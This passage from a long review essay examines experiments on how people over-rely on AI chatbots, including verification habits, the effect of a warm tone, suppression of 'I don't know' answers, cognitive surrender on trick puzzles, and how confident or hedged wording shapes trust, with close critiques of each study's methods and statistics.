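It is also hard to say how strong the patterns are. Liu and colleagues report which clusters had significantly high or low scores, but no standard effect sizes. Each window also carries the participant's score for the whole task, so ten seconds of careful work count as overreliant behaviour if the participant overrelied on the AI overall. Because a new window starts every second, two neighbouring 60-second windows share 59 seconds of the same activity. Unless the significance tests allow for this overlap, they overstate how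 certain the results are. The team say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, although they hope that such patterns could one day trigger warnings.

### Doubting the chatbot and then asking it

One of the five patterns involves people who had doubts. In the survival ranking, nine participants with high overreliance paused for a long time on the task page, then went to the chatbot and typed, deleted and retyped a message. Their questions included "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported arguing with the chatbot about their disagreement and said "it convinced me".

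These people doubted the AI's answer enough to challenge it, so they did not start out believing the AI was infallible. They still ended up with a bad ranking.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed a problem but failed to check outside sources. That seems a little unfair, since the survival task did not allow outside information. The participants could only trust their own judgement or question the chatbot, which the experimenters had told to stick to its ranking and defend it convincingly. With a search engine, some of the nine might have caught the errors.

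Outside the laboratory, people can check a chatbot's answers elsewhere, but some, like Schwartz, still ask the chatbot itself. Among the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues rated as moderately dependent, one group repeatedly asked the same questions, with phrases such as "are you sure?", despite getting consistent answers. Many of them seemed anxious about their health or a relationship. People who keep asking are hardly certain of the answer, but they still rely on the chatbot to settle the question.

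For this reason, "are you sure?" is an ambiguous sign. It can be a real challenge or a request for reassurance, depending on what the user does with the reply. Under the rating instructions in the Claude study, it normally counts as pushback, but not when the user goes on to accept more and more confident speculation.

### Who checks, and who never does

Consulting another source should be a better sign of doubt than asking the chatbot again. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot for more, click a button to search the web, or use any other site or AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

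Most participants visited a non-AI source on either all six questions or none. Eighty-two did so on all six, 63 on none, and 54 on some. If everyone had been equally likely to visit one on each question, with a chance of a little over half, about six people would have done so on all six and about two on none.

The decision to check seems to depend much more on the person than on the question. In the study's statistical model, almost all the variation in checking was between participants, and practically none was between questions. People were equally likely to check right and wrong answers, but somewhat more likely to check when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

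Trust was the strongest predictor. People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit a non-AI source (a coefficient of −2.72 on the model's log-odds scale for each standard deviation of trust). People with the same level of trust still differed by a standard deviation of 5.33 on that scale, about twice the effect of trust. Those with high trust were also less likely to consult another AI, but more likely to ask the chatbot on the page more questions.

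Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that people brought to the task, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire afterward. Someone who checked all six answers might have found that the chatbot was wrong about half of them and reported lower trust as a result, which could explain some of the link between checking and distrust.

There is another reason why never checking is a weak sign that someone believes the chatbot is infallible. The study paid £12.50 an hour, or about 21 pence a minute, plus a bonus of 10 pence for each right answer. A one-minute check therefore took time worth more than the bonus, so even someone who was certain that the chatbot was wrong would not have checked for the money alone. The 82 people who checked every time must have had other motives, such as wanting to get the answers right or to do what they thought the researchers wanted.

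Not all of the 63 people who never visited a non-AI source accepted the chatbot's word without question. Only about 13 percent of participants, or roughly 26 people, never consulted the chatbot, another AI or an ordinary website. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, so the most deferential people may be missing from the data, as in the loan and X-ray experiments.

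Checking answers doesn't show that a person's trust is well calibrated, either. Visiting more AI sources made participants slightly more accurate, but visiting more non-AI sources did not. The researchers had chosen questions on which websites conflict or give partly correct answers, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake as the chatbot's. Checking every answer is also no more selective than checking none, though it is usually safer.

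### The effect of a warm tone

Half of the participants in the same study got a warmer version of the chatbot. It gave the same answers, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to talk more. On a seven-point scale, people rated its warmth at 5.66 and the neutral version's at 4.78, which is still above the midpoint.

The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (coefficient 0.72, *p* = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise accept 40 percent of wrong answers would accept about 58 percent. The tone had no clear effect on whether people checked answers.

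Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance by making people agree when the chatbot is wrong. However, the coefficient for right answers was almost as large as the one for wrong answers, at 0.66, and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). For all answers together it was 0.47 (*p* = 0.077). The simplest reading is that warmth may make people a little more agreeable whether or not the chatbot is right. That would still be a problem for calibration, because emojis don't indicate whether an answer is accurate. But users can respond to friendliness without believing that the chatbot is infallible.

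### Signs and their innocent explanations

Most of these signs point to overreliance, or to attitudes that may lead to it. Few studies test belief in infallibility itself, and none of these three does. Researchers could test it by raising the stakes or making checking almost effortless, then seeing who still doesn't check. Until they do this with users whose words and actions they also record, each sign in the table is a reason to look more closely at a user, but not enough to show that the user believes AI is infallible.

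| What an observer sees | Study | How strong the link is | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "you know better than me" or calls the AI "Master" | Sharma and colleagues | More signs of harm at higher levels, but the same model rated both | Role play, or a comparison that is true |
| The user says "you're always right" | Sharma and colleagues | Closest to the belief in wording, but not rated separately | Politeness or exaggeration |
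| The user challenges the AI, then accepts its defence | Liu and colleagues | Nine participants in one task | A persuasive argument and no other source to consult |
| The user pastes long passages without editing | Liu and colleagues | Significant in one task, but partly built into the score | Time pressure |
| The user returns to the AI's answer for every step | Liu and colleagues | Seven participants in one cluster | A long list that is hard to remember |
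| The user starts without reading the task closely | Liu and colleagues | Indirect: careful reading went with low overreliance in two tasks | A familiar kind of task |
| The user never consults a non-AI source | Yazan and colleagues | Strongly related to trust, which people reported afterwards | Low stakes, or confidence that the AI has earned |
| The user agrees more when the AI is friendly | Yazan and colleagues | About double the odds of accepting a wrong answer, with weaker evidence overall | Ordinary responsiveness to a pleasant manner |

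## What happens to people's own doubt when an AI gives an answer?

People who can get an answer from an AI almost stop saying "I don't know", even when wrong answers cost them money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

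### Six questions about films

Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because a model trained mostly on online text is likely to make up answers about them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, usually did. Its answers about Monica's vehicle included a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a vintage Fiat 600, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. Participants never learned which model they were using.

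The researchers randomly decided who could ask the AI. Everyone was free not to answer. Two of the researchers read the responses and counted "I don't know", blanks and random typing as suspending judgement. A tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

In the first experiment, people without the AI suspended judgement on 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask it. The AI had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the team ran the experiment again with stored answers. This time the figures were 44 percent and 3 percent.

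The next three experiments added money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared next to every question without anyone having to ask for it, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
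|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (repeat) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (reminder with each question) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 (reminder with each question) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

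People with the AI attempted more questions but got far fewer right. Across the last three experiments, with no money at stake, the share of right answers was 27.5 percent without the AI and 9.2 percent with it. Because the AI was assigned at random, this drop means it made people lose about two-thirds of the right answers they would have given without it, as well as filling gaps in what they knew.

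The groups with the AI and no money at stake scored between 7 and 11 percent, about as badly as a person who copied the AI every time would have done. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the 18 stored answers as incorrect, but one says that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, and their answer key accepts "green". Another gives the *Beckham* uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". A person who copied every answer would therefore score about 6 percent, or 11 percent if they shortened the uniform answer to "white".

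The second experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without the AI or money, confidence averaged 30 and people got 28 percent right, which is a remarkably close match. With the AI, confidence averaged 76 and people got 10 percent right. (The match may be partly luck, since it isn't clear what a confidence rating means when the answer is "I don't know".)

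Some of the suspended judgement in these figures may not have been real doubt. A bored participant without the AI might type nonsense, which counts as suspending judgement, while a bored participant with the AI can copy its answer. The coding also misses some doubt among participants who had the AI, because anyone who passed on its answer with a question mark counted as having answered. Both problems exaggerate the fall from 44 to 3 percent, but neither seems big enough to explain it.

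### What ten cents changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that having the AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed that weakening. In the third, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relative increase was larger with the AI, where the rate rose from about 2 percent to 8.

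In the second experiment, money made no clear difference to how often people declined, with or without the AI. The team suspected that people had forgotten the payment rule, which appeared only once, so the team repeated it with every question in the third experiment.

Money had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. In the third experiment, people with money at stake asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. In the fourth, people using the AI always saw its answer, and money doubled the share of questions they got right, from 7 to 14 percent, so they must have overridden the AI more often. Without the AI, money made no difference to accuracy in either experiment.

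The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that having money at stake raised AI users' willingness to admit ignorance from 3 to 8 percent, compared with 44 percent for people without AI. These figures mix two experiments. In the third experiment alone, money raised the rate from 2 to 8 percent, and people without AI who had money at stake declined to answer 41 percent of the time.

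Following the AI led to larger losses. Based on the averages in the fourth experiment, a person with money at stake would lose about 4 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 39 cents with it.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

People had little besides memory to help them answer the film questions. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used puzzles that most adults can check for themselves. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, studied what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

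Each of their seven puzzles has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

Participants could open a chatbot running on GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants did not know about this manipulation and could chat with the AI about anything else, as Shaw explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026).

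In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, and about two-thirds of them could use the chatbot. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't open it.

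The figure of 80 percent makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, and people without it failed 54 percent of the puzzles. Many who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it anyway. A rough estimate of the damage comes from assuming that the chatbot affected only people who opened it. When it was set to be wrong, accuracy was 14.3 points lower than without it, and people opened it 52.8 percent of the time, so the cost for each consultation was

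14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

In about 27 of every 100 consultations in which the AI gave a wrong answer, the person would otherwise have answered correctly. That is a serious loss, but it is about a third of what the follow rate suggests.

Average confidence was 77 percent for people with the chatbot and 65 percent for those without. It did not fall reliably when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some of the extra 12 points of confidence was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and people with it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, 5 points more than people without it. People were already overconfident by about 20 points on these puzzles, and the chatbot added roughly 6 more. The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger on the film questions because the AI was almost never right there.

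Other researchers have found that people misjudge their own performance after using AI. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a Finnish study in which researchers offered participants extra pay for accurately judging how well they had done on difficult reasoning tasks. ChatGPT users still overestimated themselves, and most rarely sent more than one prompt per question. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, took this to mean that they "blindly trusted the system". That goes a bit far, because someone can send one prompt, read the answer carefully and agree with it.

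### Less time, or more reason to be careful

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47 to 33 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80 to 71 percent when the chatbot was right and from 20 to 12 percent when it was wrong.

The paper concludes that an AI that answers correctly "buffers" the effect of time pressure. People who used this AI regularly did lose fewer points than people who hardly used it, but participants chose how much to use it. Correct AI answers raised people's scores. However, in the pooled data from all three experiments, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points both without the AI and when the AI was right, so it is hard to see a buffering effect.

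People were not good at telling right advice from wrong, and time pressure did not clearly change that. With no time limit, they followed 80 percent of right answers and 75 percent of wrong ones. With a 30-second limit, they followed 67 percent of right answers and 72 percent of wrong ones.

The third experiment gave some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

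| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved the puzzle without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved it when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved it when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Here people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They followed right answers slightly more and wrong answers much less, so the difference between the two grew from 8 points to 35. The film experiments couldn't have detected this improvement because their AI was nearly always wrong, so following it less would always look like better judgement.

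A wrong AI still did harm. With bonuses and feedback, people solved 64 percent of puzzles without the chatbot but only 45.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. It is also unclear whether the money or the feedback deserves the credit for the improvement, since the same people got both. Money gives people a reason to check, while feedback shows them that the AI makes mistakes, and in the film experiments money on its own had only a modest effect. (Experiments with repeated conversations can separate what people learn from feedback.)

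### Who followed the wrong answers?

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In the first puzzle experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a three-item trust scale had 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. At the higher score, someone who would otherwise follow 80 percent of wrong answers would follow about 93 percent. Trust also predicted how often people opened the chatbot, and in the second experiment trust again predicted whether they followed its answers.

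People rated their trust after the task, as in the web-checking study by Yazan and colleagues, so a low rating may be a reaction to the chatbot's errors. This is most likely in the third puzzle experiment, where some participants had just learned which of their answers were wrong. Participants in the first two experiments got no such feedback, though some may have noticed the errors themselves and given the chatbot a lower rating.

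People who did better on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but in the second their scores did not predict how often they followed the chatbot. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, opened the chatbot less in the first experiment and solved more of the puzzles it got wrong. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting it. In the pooled data, people higher in either trait were influenced less by the AI, though both effects were much smaller than the effect of trust.

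Need for closure, the wish for a definite answer, did not predict how often people opened the chatbot or how many puzzles they solved. Among those who opened it, people with a stronger need for closure were more likely to adopt its answer, with about twice the odds for each standard deviation (*p* = 0.036). This is expected of people who dislike open questions, but it is one modest result among several tests, and Shaw and Nave left the scale out of their later experiments.

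### Did people lower their standards?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers people's threshold, meaning how sure they need to be before they will answer. A simpler explanation is that the AI's answer makes people more confident of being right, while their threshold stays the same. For example, a woman who answers whenever she is at least 40 percent sure might be only 30 percent sure of the turtle's color, so she writes "I don't know". Then an AI tells her it is grey. She thinks such systems are usually right, so she is now 76 percent sure and writes "grey", even though her threshold is still 40 percent.

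The jump in average confidence from 30 to 76 could account for most of the missing "I don't know" answers even if the threshold for answering stayed the same. To show that the threshold itself moved, researchers would have to compare equally confident people with and without the AI and see whether those with it were still more willing to answer. The second film experiment recorded confidence for every question, so the data for a first attempt already exist.

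The same example is a reason to interpret the rise in confidence cautiously. The woman is 76 percent sure that "grey" is right, but she may know that she has no idea herself. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their result with earlier research in which searching the internet made people overrate their own knowledge. But they asked how confident people were in their answer, and someone who has copied the AI's answer is largely rating their confidence in the AI.

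### Was following the AI a sensible bet?

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI got wrong so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what participants could know about the AI, not on how good it was. A tourist who takes directions from a man in a railway uniform is being reasonable, even if the man turns out to be an actor who has never been to the station.

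Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right. If *p* is now the chance that an answer is right, the expected gain in cents is

10 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. A participant who expected the AI to be right 60 percent of the time should therefore have followed it whenever they had no better idea, and should never have written "I don't know". With money at stake, confidence among people who had the AI averaged 74 percent. Given what they believed, they were right to answer.

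That belief wasn't unreasonable for someone used to better chatbots. The team asked leading models the same six questions in July 2026. In the sample answers they published, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each matched the answer key on every question except the one about Monica's car. A person who trusted a chatbot on film trivia because ChatGPT had usually been right would have done well with either model, but the study used Step 3.5 Flash.

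Shaw and Nave are more open to this reading. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it." Overriding a decent AI can certainly be costly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time, people who overrode its advice were more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one. (When it is reasonable to defer is a larger question, which depends on much more than one payment rule.)

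The sensible-bet explanation fits the puzzles less well. People can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle by reasoning, but they can check in a few seconds whether the bat and ball add up to $1.10. In the first two puzzle experiments, they had no bonus to lose by skipping the check, but in the third they did. If ten seconds of someone's time is worth about 3 cents, a check that would secure a 20-cent bonus pays off once they think there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the AI is wrong. These participants were also told after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet they still followed 58 percent of its wrong answers.

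Some of them probably did check and missed the error. Even with bonuses and feedback, people without the chatbot got 36 percent of the puzzles wrong, so someone who checks quickly can miss a wrong answer that matches their own first thought. Shaw and Nave define surrender in terms of scrutiny but measure it only by the final answer, so they cannot distinguish these people from those who did not think at all. They count anyone who ended up with the AI's wrong answer as having surrendered, and anyone who rejected it and solved the puzzle as having offloaded. Someone who spends two minutes on a puzzle and makes the same mistake as the chatbot therefore counts as having surrendered.

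### How far the results carry over

In both sets of experiments, many people had no firm answer of their own before the AI gave one. People who have already committed to an answer seem less likely to change it, at least when the AI gives no reasons. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose a question that each participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95 percent on average) and had an AI recommend the wrong answer. A one-line hint changed the participant's answer 17 percent of the time, and a conversation in which the AI argued its case changed it 42 percent of the time. If participants had thought the AI could not be wrong, the hint alone should have been enough to change their answers.

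Some groups trust AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from AI missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to take correct advice, while wrong advice misled them on only 1.7 percent of the questions they had initially got right.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) partly supports the puzzle results. On 122 items where human judgement was most needed, seeing a model's two leading answers helped people when the model was right. When it was wrong, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not, but their accuracy did not clearly fall below what they managed alone, whereas it did fall with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

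It is also uncertain how much of this is specific to AI. Neither the film nor the puzzle experiments included a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people would have copied a confident stranger just as readily. Jones and colleagues compared the two and found that people went along with the AI 83 percent of the time and with a human 65 percent of the time. But the humans were other participants with no special knowledge, and the soldier and X-ray experiments had already suggested that people rate a machine above an amateur.

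### Did participants think the AI could not be wrong?

Most participants in the film experiments probably didn't think the AI was infallible. Their average confidence in their answers was 76 out of 100, but someone who thought the AI infallible and copied its answer should have said 100. Small sums of money also changed people's answers, which should not happen if they ignored the possibility of error. In the last film experiment, where everyone saw the AI's answer, a 10-cent stake raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 6 percentage points and the share of right answers by 7. At least some people had doubts about the AI that they didn't act on when no money was at stake.

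Even with these averages, a minority of participants could have thought the AI infallible. A mean of 76 could result from everyone being about three-quarters sure, or from half the participants being certain and the other half 52 percent sure. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask people how often they expected the AI to be right, and Shaw and Nave's trust scale had only three items. The people who kept following the AI with money at stake might have thought it infallible, thought it better than guessing, or decided that 10 cents was not worth the trouble.

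To help separate these groups, researchers could repeat the film experiment and tell some participants beforehand that the AI gets most of these questions wrong. People who had copied its answers because they reasonably expected them to be right should go back to saying "I don't know". If others kept copying, their behavior would need a different explanation.

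## How do confident and hedged answers change trust?

The wording and length of a chatbot's answer affect how much people believe it, even when neither is related to whether the answer is right. Someone who doesn't know the subject has little else to judge it by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from the text alone whether an answer is right.

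The study compared two kinds of confidence in the same answer. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which chatbots do not normally display. Human confidence is a reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely each matches the model's actual accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

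### Measuring the two gaps

In the experiments, 301 participants in the United States each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. Some participants read the models' normal explanations, and others read versions with altered wording and length.

To measure calibration error, the team grouped answers by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of each of 50 answers, and 60 percent of them are right. They are 50 percent sure of each of another 50, and half of those are right. The differences are 30 points and zero, which average to 15 points, or a calibration error of 0.15.

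The measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people reading normal explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
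| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, people reading normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With normal explanations, people did only a little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right. The calibration gap was large for the two older models and almost disappeared for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the largest discrimination gap of the three.

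Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The team wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63 percent of the 336 used in the experiment. A person who expected the usual 85 percent would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions cannot explain the discrimination gap, because high expectations raise confidence in both right and wrong answers.

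### Longer answers and matched wording

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words respectively. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. This is reasonable with human speakers, because someone who can explain an answer at length often knows the subject, but an LLM can produce a fluent paragraph in support of almost any answer.

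The altered explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose with each step. But the content of the explanations changed too, because the team had asked the models to explain *why* they were unsure. One hedged answer to a physics question even gave a different option as correct. Readers who doubted an answer like that were reacting to its content as well as its opening words.

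Participants saw the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the team kept only the judgements where it did. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" up to a probability of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. People's calibration and discrimination both improved, as the table shows.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence, and the team picked the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers had a calibration error of 0.20 and a discrimination score of 0.65, so the improvement was a little over half of that shown in the table.

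Participants got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and they agreed with the AI 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of the same questions. The matched wording helped people see which answers to doubt, but most did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

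### How people read hedges

In English, people respond strongly to hedges. In the trivia task of *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96 percent of responses that began "I am certain it's" and on none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Phrases in between were less predictable. People relied on 52 percent of responses that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68 percent of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's". This difference may be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

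Whether a hedge is in the first person may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges in an AI's answers to medical questions in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). First-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree with the AI less often and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Later papers disagree about the accuracy result. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the study as finding no gain in accuracy, while *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites it as evidence that hedges can improve accuracy.

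The same hedge can also affect trust differently in another language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening of an AI's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the response or look the answer up. They relied on confident openings 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied on hedged responses more in Japanese than in English.

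Rathi and colleagues treat this discounting of Japanese hedges as a risk, but it may also be sensible. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, and so did GPT-4o in Japanese, where 59 percent of the phrases it used to express certainty or doubt were weak ones such as "I think". GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it hedged, so a reader who gave its hedges little weight would have lost little information.

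How sure a phrase sounds is separate from how much people rely on it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give a probability range for how confident an AI seemed in its answer. Japanese speakers rated highly confident phrases lower than speakers of the other six languages did, yet in the geography task, reliance on confident phrases was highest in Japanese. The two studies used different people and phrases, so the contrast is only suggestive. The ranges were also wide, averaging 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi, so even a carefully chosen hedge conveys only a rough probability.

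People seem to rely most on plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt. Rathi and colleagues report that people relied on these even more than on answers that expressed certainty. A user who tells a chatbot to leave out its hedges is therefore asking for the kind of answer people are least likely to question.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In most of these experiments, the hedges had no connection to the AI's mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues varied that connection. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a human saw the target pattern and an AI saw the 24 available pieces. The human described a piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and the AI chose and placed one. In the puzzles used for the study, it chose the right piece only 36 percent of the time.

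The 210 participants took the human's role. They read each conversation up to one of the AI's moves, rated how likely the move was to be right, and chose whether to accept it, change it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
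| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the AI sound less confident. The description gave people something to compare with the instruction, so they could find some of the errors themselves.

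The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which requires already knowing the answers. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59 to 34 percent. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79 to 74 percent, which could easily be chance. People also accepted fewer of the wrong moves without hedges, 37 percent instead of 51. Seeing the AI express doubt about some moves may have lowered their opinion of it in general.

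A real chatbot has to decide for itself when to hedge. To imitate this, the team asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever the probabilities were spread widely across the pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. With the hedges, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent for those wrong moves and from 87 to 49 percent for the right ones. Acceptance of the wrong moves without hedges rose slightly, from 56 to 62 percent, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

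Random hedges would have done nearly as well as these "imperfect" ones, since about 69 percent of the hedges landed on wrong moves and 64 percent of all the moves were wrong. The drop from 87 to 49 percent comes from only 13 moves, and the team did not test it for significance. Their tests found no significant difference between the model's own hedges and no hedges, but people discriminated significantly worse with the model's own hedges than with the perfectly placed ones.

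### Why a misplaced hedge harms calibration

Calibrated trust should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so hedging a right answer makes trust less calibrated. On the moves where the model's uncertainty triggered a hedge, participants rated right moves 82 out of 100 for likely correctness and wrong moves 62 when they saw no hedge. With the hedge, the ratings were 59 and 52. The hedge lowered trust in both, but more for right moves, which shrank the gap from 20 points to 7.

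In the earlier example of 100 questions, the AI gets 90 right and a user working alone would get 60 right. If the AI hedges on 10 answers and the user answers those questions alone, the user can get 94 right, like the discerning user, when the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers. When the hedges fall at random, the user gets 87 right, like the random doubter, which is worse than the 90 they would get by ignoring every hedge.

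How well placed must the hedges be? If the AI hedges on a share *h*ᵥ of its wrong answers and a share *h*ᵣ of its right ones, then

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = (wrong answers / right answers) × (*h*ᵥ / *h*ᵣ).

Here the first fraction is 10/90, or 1 to 9. Setting an answer aside helps when the AI's chance of being right is below the user's own 60 percent, which means the odds that the answer is wrong must be above 2 to 3. The AI therefore has to hedge on its wrong answers at more than six times the rate it hedges on its right ones.

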